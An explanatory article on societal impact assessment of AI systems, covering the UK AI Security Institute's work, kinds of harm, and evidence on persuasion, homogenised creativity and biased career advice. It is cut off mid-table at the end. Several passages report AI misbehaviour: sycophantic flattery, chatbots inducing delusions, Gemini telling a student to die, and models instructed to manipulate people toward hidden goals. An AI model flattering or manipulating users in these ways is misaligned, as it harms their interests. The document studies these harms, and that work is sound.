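# Societal impact assessment of AI systems and the use of harms to users in choosing later evaluations

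## What a societal impact assessment of AI is

A societal impact assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) is a documented study of how an AI system affects its users and the society around them, and of what its makers or overseers will do about those effects. Most AI testing instead measures what a model can do, such as repair software, answer examination questions or explain a laboratory procedure. The two overlap, since a model that cannot write persuasively will not persuade anyone, but a model that does very well in examinations can still give a lonely user bad advice.

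### Models, systems and tests

An AI *model* is a trained network, a very large set of numbers that a developer has adjusted until it turns inputs into useful outputs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is an example. An AI *system* is a model together with its interface, standing instructions, safeguards and the setting in which it is used. ChatGPT is a system, and so is a homework helper that a school builds on the same model. *Deployment* means making a system available to its real users, as when a company opens a new chatbot to the public. The distinction between model and system matters here because people encounter systems, and the same model may have very different effects in a tutoring app for children and at a bank's fraud desk.

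An *evaluation* is a structured test of a model or system, or of its effects on people. For example, researchers might give half of a group of volunteers a chatbot and the other half a search engine, then compare what they learned. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare models. SWE-bench, for instance, scores models on fixing bugs in real open-source software. In *red teaming*, people try to get a model to behave in dangerous or forbidden ways. A biologist might spend a day trying to persuade a chatbot to answer questions it normally refuses.

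*Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, describes how the UK's AI Safety Institute combined such methods. Ilott and Leung then led the institute, a government body, as director and chief technology officer. The institute used automated benchmarks with hundreds of questions to assess a model's abilities quickly. Red teamers with expert knowledge of a particular threat then worked through scenarios in more depth. The institute also ran "human uplift" studies, in which novices or computer science undergraduates attempted a potentially harmful task with AI, and researchers measured how much the AI helped. Although these studies have human subjects, they measure what a person with a chatbot could do to others, not how the chatbot affects that person.

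### Where impact assessment comes from

Impact assessment began in other fields. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies since 1970 to document the environmental effects of a major project, and the alternatives to it, before going ahead. Other countries copied the requirement, and planners began to assess effects on communities too, such as those a dam or motorway would disrupt. In the 1990s, privacy officials adapted the method to databases. A privacy impact assessment identifies what personal information a project will collect, who will see it, and what could go wrong for the people it describes. AI impact assessments draw on both environmental and privacy assessments, and legislators have since written versions of them into law.

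Societal impact assessment of AI borrows from earlier assessments of projects such as dams. A dam's assessor has to know which villages lie downstream, how people use the river now, and which authority will grant or refuse permission, none of which an engineer needs to know to test the strength of the concrete. Similarly, an AI assessment adds affected people, a setting of use and a decision to the test results. If a model scores well on medical questions, its assessor still needs to know whether a nurse will consult it with a colleague nearby or a frightened patient will consult it alone. She also has to consider people who never use the system, such as a patient whose nurse relied on it. And she needs to report to someone who can delay the release, change the product or withdraw it, because otherwise no one can act on her findings.

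### The British programme of 2023 and 2024

The British government gave the clearest early statement of this idea for advanced AI. In November 2023, at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, it launched the AI Safety Institute, the first state-backed organisation devoted to the safety of the most advanced models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) named four areas for early evaluations: what malicious people might do with AI, societal impacts, how well a system's safeguards hold, and whether humans might lose control of it. Under societal impacts, it listed psychological impacts, privacy harms, manipulation and persuasion, biased outputs, systemic discrimination, and effects on democracy and on trust in institutions.

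The department planned to study these effects differently from ordinary model testing. It expected that integrating AI into society would worsen harms that existing systems were already causing, so it wanted evaluations both before and after deployment, with the later work "drawing from usage data and incident reporting". It also proposed a clear process for academics and the public to report harms from deployed systems, and suggested that the institute collate and share data on how people were using AI. Together, these proposals form a loop in which harms to users reach a public body, which then evaluates systems with those harms in mind.

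In its approach to evaluations, published in February 2024, the AI Safety Institute (2024) defined the work of its societal impacts team as evaluating "the direct impact of advanced AI systems on both individuals and society". This included how far people are affected by interacting with such systems and which tasks they use them for at home and at work. The institute also had workstreams on misuse, autonomous systems and safeguards. Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, was to lead the societal impacts team of researchers, engineers and behavioural and social scientists.

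However, the same document defines evaluations in a way that does not fit this programme, as "assessing the capabilities of an advanced AI system". The institute listed four techniques: automated question sets, red teaming, human uplift studies, and tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. These test what a model can do, what a bad actor could do with it, or how well its safeguards hold. None would detect that a user had come to depend on a chatbot for company. A typical result from the period was that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023, which is useful to know, but it involved no people. Even the institute's test of whether a model gives teenagers different career advice according to class and sex used invented profiles.

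The institute also chose which models to test mainly by the estimated risk that they had harmful capabilities. It used the computing power spent on training as one rough guide to that risk, and it also considered how accessible a system would be. A companion app with a million devoted users might therefore never have been a top priority for testing if it was built on a modest model.

There was a practical case for the narrow definition, because a system has no ordinary users to study before release and the institute wanted to give governments early warning. The institute also said that its evaluations were preliminary and that it aimed to base its societal tests more closely on realistic user behaviour. But it lacked the decision-making power that gives an impact assessment its purpose. It was not a regulator, would not designate any system as safe, and took no responsibility for companies'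 release decisions.

The mismatch between "direct impact" and "capabilities" leaves open what counts as an impact. A changed belief, a habit of confiding in a chatbot and a decline in public trust could all count, though the last may harm everyone a little without harming any user in particular. It is also hard to know whether an AI system caused a harm. Usage data can show that a worrying conversation took place, and an incident report can show that somebody came to harm, but neither establishes the cause by itself. Even if investigators do establish it, it is unclear how the finding should shape later tests. Harms among today's users might be the best available guide to what evaluators should look for in the next model. But they might also draw attention to whatever is easiest to see, and a model that passes the resulting tests might still harm people in ways the tests miss.

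### What became of the workstream

The AI Security Institute's societal work began to shift within its first year. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute still promised to evaluate direct impact, but its examples were now psychological: whether a system could manipulate people's beliefs, and whether its advice was safe and beneficial. The societal impacts team had also taken on criminal misuse and "social destabilisation". The institute acknowledged in the same post that automated testing does not mirror real-world usage, and that nobody should draw strong claims from it alone.

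On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, put chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse at the centre of the institute's work and ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the focus had been on security from the start. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier remit and research. As The Independent recalled, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised in 2023 that the institute would explore the whole range of risks, including social harms such as bias and misinformation. The two pieces of societal research in the institute's February 2024 paper, one on image models and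 one on career advice, both tested for bias.

Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the parliamentary science committee that his department would deal with bias through other schemes, including a Fairness Innovation Challenge. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, was among the critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

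The rest of the societal programme continued under other names. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (2025) divides it between two teams, Human Influence and Societal Resilience. Human Influence runs laboratory studies with human participants on persuasion, deception, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and influence too subtle for a user to notice. One of its aims was to find out whether people who take advice from AI on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. Societal Resilience, a new activity that year, set out to track how businesses, organisations and individuals were using AI, through data collection, interviews, case studies and field observation. This work is closer to impact assessment than any technique in the 2024 list.

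The new team assumed that the greatest risks of a technology mostly come from how people deploy and adopt it, rather than from the technology itself. *Navigating the uncharted*, published by the AI Security Institute in July 2025, lists the team's four priorities: overreliance on AI in critical services, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and instability in financial markets. The team chose these partly because it believed it could track and mitigate them. That is a sensible rule for a small team, but it makes harms that leave few traces less likely to be chosen.

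In December 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* narrowed the institute's account of its field to societal impacts "closely coupled with capability progress", leaving out more diffuse economic and environmental effects. Its findings on politics suggest that even these impacts may not closely follow capability. Larger models shifted participants' attitudes more than smaller ones did in conversations about political issues, so the capability to persuade was growing. But people who researched political questions with a chatbot gained accurate beliefs and shed false ones to almost exactly the same extent as people who searched the internet themselves. The institute notes that other researchers have found otherwise, and it regards the question as open. Measuring persuasiveness alone would have given it no reason to expect chatbots and internet searches to affect beliefs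 so similarly.

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic a model is, meaning how readily it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In June Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, including Summerfield and others at the institute, described four experiments with 6,923 people in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026). AI systems out-persuaded professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The last experiment measured what people did with their money rather than their stated opinions, and AI systems were nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

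Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute's operating model is built around seeing new models before release, but that it has no legal power to make companies share them. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed only after 17 days. The following month the British government returned to incident reporting. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers committed to examining how to identify and report near misses involving autonomous agents and essential services such as hospitals and utilities, whereas the 2023 proposal was for a channel through which any member of the public could report a harm.

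## Harm to a user, harm to a group and harm to society

In 2023 the British government proposed letting members of the public report harms from AI to an official body. Officials at such a body would need a rule for what to count. Some reports would come from users whom a chatbot had misled. Others would come from people who had never used one, such as a job applicant whose fraud conviction a chatbot had invented. A teacher might complain that her pupils' essays had begun to sound alike, even though each pupil was pleased with his own. Tests on users would detect only some of these harms.

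### Harm to a user

*User-level harm* is a setback to the interests of a person who uses an AI system, arising from that use. A person's interests are the things they have a stake in, such as their health, savings, friendships and understanding of their own situation. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea of harm as a setback to interests. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) adapted it to AI in *Beyond the individual*, defining harm as a "wrongful setback to or thwarting of an interest". Lawyers need the word "wrongful" because somebody has to answer for a harm in court. The definition here drops it because an assessor usually has to record a setback before anyone knows who was at fault. If a user falls ill after taking the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice, the illness counts as user-level harm whether or not anyone was negligent.

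A setback also has to be measured against a baseline. The baseline should be what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot, rather than the person's condition before using it. Someone whose depression lifts over six months of talking to a chatbot is still worse off if he would otherwise have seen a therapist who helped him in two months. A mediocre answer about chest pain harms a woman who would otherwise have phoned a doctor, but may help one who would have ignored the pain. When a company is choosing between two versions of a product, the baseline is the other version. The same conversation can be harmful against one baseline and beneficial against another, so an assessor has to say which she is using.

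A user's own judgement is evidence of harm, but it is not conclusive. Nobody knows better than the user whether a conversation left her frightened or ashamed. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions and found users complaining that ChatGPT had induced delusions or addiction, or had blamed them for its own limitations. People who are having a delusion do not usually report it as one, so posts about delusions probably come mostly from people who have recovered or from those around them. Users can also miss benefits. In a story-writing experiment described below, readers rated stories more highly when the writers had received ideas from AI, but the writers' ratings of their own stories did not differ significantly.

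A hard case is the user who likes a conversation that misleads him. Users sometimes approve of conversations that researchers judge to be disempowering, as a later section describes. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether his business plan is sound. It praises the plan, he gives the conversation the top rating, and he invests his savings and loses them. This is clearly a harm, because he cares about his savings and would withdraw the rating if he knew what had happened. The case is less clear if he never acts on the plan and never learns that it was bad. He was still harmed, though only slightly, because he asked whether the plan was sound and so had a stake in the answer. He would have had no such stake if he had asked for a story about becoming a millionaire.

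A reasonable test is whether the user would still approve if he knew what was false in the exchange and what followed from it. This test respects his values without relying on his mistaken beliefs. It works less well when months of conversation have changed his values, since he may approve on reflection only because they changed.

### People who never used the system

The job applicant with the invented conviction suffered a serious individual harm, but not a user-level one, because the user was the recruiter who asked about her. He may have lost a good candidate, but he will probably never find out, and the conversation looks like any other. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, describe a worse case, in which the user asks for fake sexual images of someone and gets exactly what he asked for. Harm can also reach people less directly. *Affective AI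 Safety* (2026) points out that long emotional involvement with a chatbot can change how a user treats other people, who may suffer even if they have never used the system.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) draws on 9,001 incidents from three public databases and cites earlier research finding that the people harmed are often not the system's users. Two of its examples involve Google's parent company, Alphabet, in November 2024. In one, the Gemini chatbot told one of its users, a student, to die. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which threatened their revenue and press freedom. The outlets lost these readers because of searches that other people made.

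### Groups and institutions

Smuha distinguishes two further kinds of harm. *Collective harm* is the sum of similar harms to the members of a group, who may be strangers. *Societal harm* is a setback to an interest that society as a whole holds, beyond the interests of individuals. She illustrates both with a facial recognition system that works badly for people of colour. A man whom the police stop because of a false match suffers an individual harm, and the people whom the system treats this way suffer a collective harm as a group. The system also causes societal harm, because everyone, including people of other colours and people whom no camera ever scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

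If only people have interests, then societal harm is a very large number of small individual harms, most of them indirect. Smuha's examples are consistent with this view, since the interest in honest courts belongs to people too. Whether the view is right makes little difference to an assessor, because either way she could interview every defendant whose case an AI system had affected and still not learn whether the public had lost confidence in the courts.

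Smuha gives three reasons why individuals are unlikely to challenge such harms. They may not know that a system has affected them (the knowledge gap problem). Their own loss may be too small to justify a complaint (the threshold problem). Or they may have consented in return for some personal gain, with little thought for anyone else (the egocentrism problem). Societal harm also tends to emerge late and to result from the accumulated conduct of many organisations. Smuha found the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act weak on societal harm. It would have banned certain manipulative systems only where they caused "physical or psychological harm", so it would not have covered manipulation that damaged an election without injuring anyone in particular.

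Company filings in the United States fit this account. Listed companies there must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For 1,901 incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether the company responsible had disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. They found no such disclosure for 41% of the incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society. The number of people who share a harm explains only part of this pattern. Companies disclosed almost nothing about disinformation, damage to the information ecosystem or concentration of power, whoever the victims were. The researchers think this is because harms to the public at large rarely give any one person a claim against the company.

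### The case of the call centres

*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs in October 2026, found that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight. In middle-income countries, call centre jobs grew in step with other white-collar jobs until ChatGPT appeared. Since then, call centre jobs have stalled or declined while other white-collar jobs have kept growing. Of the workers who leave call centres, 10.8% move to better-paid fields such as technical support or software, and half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

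It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan points out that contact centres and related businesses in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. This growth contrasts with a projection, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, that the Philippine outsourcing industry will lose almost 90% of its jobs to AI. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that AI may be making cross-border trade in labour easier by lowering language barriers. But Punongbayan warns that industry totals cannot isolate the effect of AI, because hiring might have been stronger without it. Proposed American restrictions on offshoring could also depress hiring.

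Suppose that AI is responsible for part of the decline. A customer who gets a refund from a chatbot in two minutes is a user who benefits. The agent who would have taken her call does not use that chatbot and may lose his job. If thousands of agents lose their jobs, the losses add up to a collective harm, at least on a definition without the word "wrongful", since replacing workers with a cheaper method is not ordinarily a legal wrong. There may also be a societal harm. Revelio cites research from the International Labour Organization showing that entry-level office jobs have given women and young workers in lower-income countries a route into lasting, decent work. If that route closes, the people harmed will include those who have not yet applied for such a job and so will not appear in any list of redundancies.

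Some support agents are users themselves. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped support staff resolve 15% more customer problems per hour, with the least experienced benefiting most. An AI assistant could make an agent better at her job, but she could still lose that job because her colleagues have the same assistant and the firm needs fewer agents. Researchers who measured only her productivity would record a gain and miss the job loss.

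### How individual gains can add up to a loss

The same thing can happen when everyone affected is a user. For example, 1,000 people might be applying for similar jobs, and each can use a chatbot to improve her application letter. Using it benefits her by 1 unit but harms each of the other 999 applicants by 0.002 units, because their letters look slightly worse in comparison. If all 1,000 use the chatbot, each gains 1 unit and loses 999 × 0.002 = 1.998 units, so each ends up 0.998 units worse off than if nobody had used it.

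| Applicants using the chatbot | Result for each user | Result for each non-user | Total for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.000 | −0.002 | −0.998 |
| 500 | +0.002 | −1.000 | −499 |
| 1,000 | −0.998 | (none left) | −998 |

Suppose that researchers test the chatbot by varying one applicant's use while everyone else's use stays the same. If the others all use it, she ends up at −0.998 with the chatbot and −1.998 without it. If none of them do, she ends up at +1 with it and 0 without it. Either way, the researchers correctly find that using the chatbot gains her 1.

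A larger trial does not help if it draws both groups from the same pool of applicants. With 500 users and 500 non-users, the difference between the groups is 1.002, so the chatbot looks slightly better than in the smaller trial. At least half of that apparent benefit is harm to the comparison group, whose members are a full unit worse off than they would have been without the chatbot. To find the loss, researchers would have to compare whole pools of applicants, some with the chatbot and some without.

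The applicants will not find the harm by themselves either, because each does better by using the chatbot whatever the others do. A loss of 0.002 is also far too small for anyone to complain about, which is Smuha's threshold problem. But every loss in the example falls on an identifiable person, so user-level evidence can miss a harm even if society has no interests beyond those of its members.

### Better stories that resemble one another

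Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found something similar in an experiment on fiction. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults, and randomly assigned them to work unaided, with the option of requesting one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of requesting up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

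Readers rated stories from the group with up to five AI ideas 8.1% higher than unaided stories for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which meant roughly how publishable they were. Writers who had scored low on a separate creativity test gained most, and the most creative gained little. But the stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured how close each story was in meaning to the average of the others in its group. With one AI idea available, similarity rose by 10.7% of the full range among unaided stories, and with five it rose by 8.9%. The writers had stayed close to the model's ideas. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer has a reason to use AI but the variety of stories shrinks as more of them do.

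The experiment did not show that anyone was worse off. The shift toward similar stories was modest, the stories were very short, and writers could not discuss the ideas with the model or ask for something different. The experiment also did not test whether readers minded the similarity, which would matter more across all the books in a shop than in what one person reads in an evening.

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. A meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found that help from AI raised the creativity of people's work by 0.27 standard deviations and cut the diversity of their ideas by 0.86. The figure for diversity rests on only six comparisons from four studies, one of them Doshi and Hauser's own, with 1,017 participants. Without the most extreme result, the reduction in diversity falls to 0.66. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies in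 which essays by people added about two to eight times as much to collective diversity as essays by GPT-4. But those studies compare people with a model working alone, so they probably exaggerate the loss of diversity when people only take advice from a model. Outside the laboratory, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 52,000 chess players. Feedback from AI improved their play, but they converged on similar opening moves.

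Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, explain why quality and diversity behave so differently as AI spreads. Quality belongs to a single piece of work. If a fraction *x* of people use AI, average quality is a simple weighted average of the two groups, and it changes in a straight line as *x* grows. Diversity is a property of pairs. To measure it, one picks two works at random and asks how different they are, so there are three kinds of pair to consider:

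D(x) = (1 − x)² × D(human, human) + 2x(1 − x) × D(human, AI) + x² × D(AI, AI)

Here "AI" means work made with AI, and each D on the right is the average difference between the two works in that kind of pair. When 10% of people use AI, only 1% of pairs consist of two AI-aided works. At 50% adoption the figure is 25%, and at 90% it is 81%. If AI-aided works resemble one another, the resemblance therefore barely affects overall diversity when few people use AI, but largely determines it when most people do. Under this formula, diversity can even rise at first if AI-aided works differ more from human works than human works differ from one another. A small pilot might therefore produce reassuring results that would not hold once most people had adopted the system.

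*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants wrote very short stories or proposed hypotheses, such as why the stars might be vanishing one by one. People working alone suggested that an artist was erasing an illusion, that a cloud was passing or that aliens were draining the stars' energy, while three sample answers from the AI all involved dark matter. As AI adoption increased, quality generally rose and diversity generally fell, most steeply where users copied the AI's answer. Diversity fell less when people and AI both contributed, though it was still lower than among people working alone. Finer-grained collaboration and a mixture of AI models or personas also helped preserve diversity. These results support the paper's view that working with AI does not inevitably narrow the range of ideas.

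### Harms of the chatbot form

A mixture of models will help less if the models are alike. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which models of different sizes and from different developers, asked for a metaphor for time, all gave one of the same two answers. They attribute some of the harm to the chatbot format, because a chatbot usually gives a single confident reply and rarely signals that the matter is open to dispute, whereas a search engine returns a page of sources that may disagree. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) similarly argues that the "single, authoritative voice" allows several harms to reach users, including the narrowing of opinion, although unbalanced training data and a culturally narrow group of human raters also contribute.

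If this argument is right, the usual way of testing models will miss the problem. An evaluator who compares two chatbots may find no difference because both have the harmful feature. She needs a different baseline, such as a search engine, a list of competing answers or no AI at all. The AI Security Institute's study of political beliefs used internet search as its baseline and found almost no difference in accuracy. That counts against the idea that the chatbot form misinforms people, at least on those questions. The study does not show whether a thousand chatbot users end up with a narrower range of opinions than a thousand search engine users, because it measured accuracy, which researchers can score one person at a time, like the quality of a story.

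The argument about form can also be overstated. Ghosh and colleagues include fake sexual images among the harms that chatbots have made easier to cause. But they also describe websites where a user only has to upload a photograph, so removing the conversation would not protect the person pictured.

### What evidence about users can establish

An assessor can estimate the collective harm to a population of users from user-level data alone when what happens to one user does not depend on how many others use the system. Bad advice about medicines roughly meets this condition. If a chatbot's advice causes one extra hospital admission per 100,000 users, ten million similar users will have about 100 extra admissions. A full account of the effects on society would also have to include non-users, some of whom might benefit, for instance from shorter waits to see a doctor.

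Adding up the effects on individual users does not give the effect on society when users affect one another, as the job applicants did, or when the concern is how people's work or opinions relate to one another. In those cases, a gain to the average user is not evidence that society has gained. Researchers have to compare schools, workplaces or towns with different levels of use, or compare many people's output. To study the effects on call centres, they need employment records that include people who have never used the system.

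Harm to institutions is harder still to measure. Smuha suggests that a public agency should monitor the effects of AI on interests such as the rule of law, and that it could break these interests down into measurable parts, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index. But such an index changes slowly and for many reasons, so it will seldom show the effect of AI in particular. Studies of individual users can still help by showing how a wider harm might come about. Doshi and Hauser, for example, found that stories by writers who could request AI ideas were about 5% more similar to those ideas than unaided stories were. This comparison of individual stories with individual ideas gave a reason to expect that the stories would grow more like one another.

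## Capability, behaviour and effect on people

Claims about an AI system's capability, its behaviour and its effect on people each need their own evidence. Suppose researchers worry that chatbots persuade patients to stop taking prescribed medicines. They could show that a model is capable of this by asking it to argue for stopping. They could show that it tends to behave this way by sending it a thousand ordinary questions about side effects and counting the answers that recommend stopping. They could show an effect on people by finding that patients who used the chatbot stopped their medicines more often than similar patients who didn't use it, and became more ill.

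One successful attempt is enough to show that a model has a capability, but researchers can't rule the capability out even after many failures, because a better request might have worked. They measure behaviour as how often a model responds in a certain way, so the result depends on which questions they choose. A model that answers calm, well-spelled questions sensibly might do worse with a frightened user. To show an effect on people, researchers need to study people and have some way to estimate how they would have fared without the chatbot.

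Nearly any chatbot can write bad medical advice, for example as dialogue in a play, without harming anyone. A model that wrongly recommends stopping a medicine in one answer out of 10,000 behaves well by most standards. But if patients ask it five million questions a week about stopping a medicine, it will give that advice 500 times. Some of those patients will ignore it, and pharmacists will talk others out of it. A lack of capability can also cause harm, such as when a model cannot identify a drug interaction.

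Capability also depends on the setting. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) distinguishes what a model can do under any conditions from what it can do under particular conditions, which might include a finished product's filters.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes nine experiments, with 10,101 participants, that measured a model's behaviour separately from its effect on people. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, counted how often the model used manipulative cues. They also measured how far participants' beliefs or actions changed, compared with people who read static information cards instead of talking to a model. In one condition, they told the model to use particular manipulative cues in pursuit of a hidden goal. That condition tests how a model can affect people when told to manipulate them, which may differ from how it affects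 ordinary users. The researchers treat the change in participants as a proxy for harm, but a change can be harmless, such as when a chatbot talks someone out of a false belief.

### Misinformation at three layers

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts evaluations into three layers. The *capability* layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, including its outputs and training data. The *human interaction* layer covers the people who use the system and what happens to them. The *systemic impact* layer covers the society, economy and natural environment around it. The idea comes from safety engineering, where engineers found that they could not judge a complex system by checking each component separately and adding up the results.

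The capability layer also includes behaviour in the sense used here, such as how often a system produces stereotypes or factual errors. Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as their worked example, which shows that a good result at one layer guarantees little at the next.

At the capability layer, evaluators mostly measure whether a system's statements are true. Some compare its answers with Wikipedia or a database of facts, and others check whether each statement can be traced to a source. The benchmark TruthfulQA measures how often a model repeats falsehoods learned from human writing. A model that does well on these tests makes few false statements on questions with settled answers, but it may do worse on a new disease, where the accepted facts change from month to month. Tracing a statement to a source also does not show that the source is reliable.

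Whether an output is true also doesn't reliably predict whether it will mislead people. Hardly anyone will believe a realistic fake video of a cat scuba diving, but a genuine photograph with a false caption may fool thousands. Weidinger and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how credible an output looks and how much it would matter to the public, for instance if it showed police brutality just before an election. Credibility depends on the viewer's knowledge and prior beliefs, so evaluators cannot measure it fully without studying viewers.

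At the human interaction layer, researchers test whether a system's output deceives people. They might ask participants to pick out the false items in a mixed set, or measure beliefs before and after a conversation with a chatbot. Such experiments can miss small effects. Suppose that 10% of people believe a false claim and that using a chatbot raises this to 11%. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.7 percentage points, so the researchers would probably not detect the increase. Among 100 million users, the same increase would mean that a million more people believed the claim.

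Evaluations can also miss harm by testing the wrong items. Earlier research on social media found that when some false content carries a warning label, people may put more trust in content without one. A developer who tested only the labelled items would conclude that the labels worked and miss this effect.

At the systemic layer, researchers study whole populations. They can track public trust in the media, or estimate how much of what people read is false and machine-made. One team that Weidinger and colleagues cite compared activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, between places with more and less access to a generative AI system. Even if public trust held steady, some individuals might still have been misled, and trust might have fallen without fact-checkers. Researchers can measure such effects only once many people are using the system, which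 is too late to prevent the first harms.

Evaluators don't have to study the layers in order. Before a system exists, economists can forecast its effects on jobs, and psychologists can study how people come to believe false claims. But evaluators have concentrated on the system itself. When Weidinger and colleagues collected the available safety evaluations of generative AI in October 2023, most were at the capability layer and three quarters tested text. They found four for audio and none for video, although people tend to find false video more believable than false text.

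### Tests of the base system

*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) divides social impacts into two categories. The first contains what evaluators can measure in a *base system*, meaning a model and its components before anyone has chosen an application for it: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance, privacy, financial costs, environmental costs, and the labour of people who label data and moderate content. The second contains what evaluators have to assess among people and in society: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and the wider environment.

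Each technical category connects to at least one social category. For example, an evaluator can show without involving users that a model answers worse in Bengali than in English. Whether this widens inequality depends on how many Bengali speakers rely on the model and what other sources they could consult.

The line between the base system and its effects on people is not exact. A worker who labels violent images all day may suffer before the system has any users, yet Solaiman and colleagues list her labour under the base system. Weidinger and colleagues put such workers in the human interaction layer because the system's outputs affect them directly. That placement fits the facts better, but Solaiman and colleagues' list draws workers to the attention of assessors who might otherwise consider only customers.

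Solaiman and colleagues accept that tests without context give only narrow insight, but they think such tests are still worthwhile, partly because some patterns are unacceptable in any context. A model that recites private individuals' bank details would be an example. Stereotypes are harder to judge, because the evaluator has to decide in advance which associations are harmful. Weidinger and colleagues mention one test that counted the association of "Norwegian" with "salmon" as a stereotype.

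### Career advice for invented teenagers

Many earlier tests measured bias that had no obvious consequence for anyone, so the AI Safety Institute designed a model-only test of career advice, where bias could plausibly affect a user's earnings. The institute generated profiles of teenagers with various academic interests, hobbies and personality traits, then varied the teenager's sex, or the parents' occupations as a stand-in for social class. The model played a friend, as some companion apps do, who had learned these details over the course of a relationship and recommended a main career.

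One profile described a teenager interested in French and history. When the parents were affluent, 93% of the model's answers were diplomacy and 4% were history. When the parents were less affluent, 13% were diplomacy and 74% were history.

This is good evidence about behaviour. The teenager's interests were the same in both cases, so the parents' circumstances must have changed the advice. A capability test would not have shown this effect, because the model was able to recommend diplomacy to the less affluent teenager and sometimes did.

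The institute's test did not measure anyone's earnings, because no real teenagers took part. For the bias to affect pay, real teenagers would have to tell a chatbot about their parents' jobs, take its advice when they would otherwise have chosen differently, enter the career, and earn a different amount as a result. Suppose that 5% of them aim for whichever career the model recommends, that one in ten of those who aim for diplomacy gets in, and that diplomats earn £20,000 a year more than these teenagers otherwise would. The gap of 80 percentage points in the advice would then produce a gap of 0.4 percentage points in the number who become diplomats, or £80 a year for the average teenager. If half of them follow the advice, the figure is £800. If historians earn more than diplomats, the less affluent teenagers gain instead. All of these numbers except the 80 points are invented, and the institute's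 test could not have provided them.

The test also compares two sets of advice without measuring whether either is good. A model that recommended diplomacy to everyone 93% of the time would pass, even if most of the teenagers were very shy. On the other hand, a reader might reasonably object to the bias regardless of its effect on earnings, arguing that a poorer child deserves the same advice as a richer one.

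The institute wrote only that the bias "plausibly" affected earnings, and it presented the test at the Bletchley summit as a demonstration rather than as robust research. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give the advice to some real students and not others, then follow both groups for years. This would be a longer version of the trials that others have run with AI tutors.

### The same answer for different users

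In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) kept the AI's answers the same and varied the person who might act on them. They used AI models to turn about 2,700 Reddit posts on health and personal finance into general questions. They chose 48 of these, such as how to lose weight without gyms or expensive diet plans, and put them to three leading models of 2025.

The researchers also recruited people with postgraduate degrees and professional experience in healthcare or financial advice, who invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without a client profile and again for particular clients.

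| Advice and client | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, no profile | 5.04 | 4.62 | 4.91 |
| Finance, low vulnerability | 5.76 | 5.36 | 5.60 |
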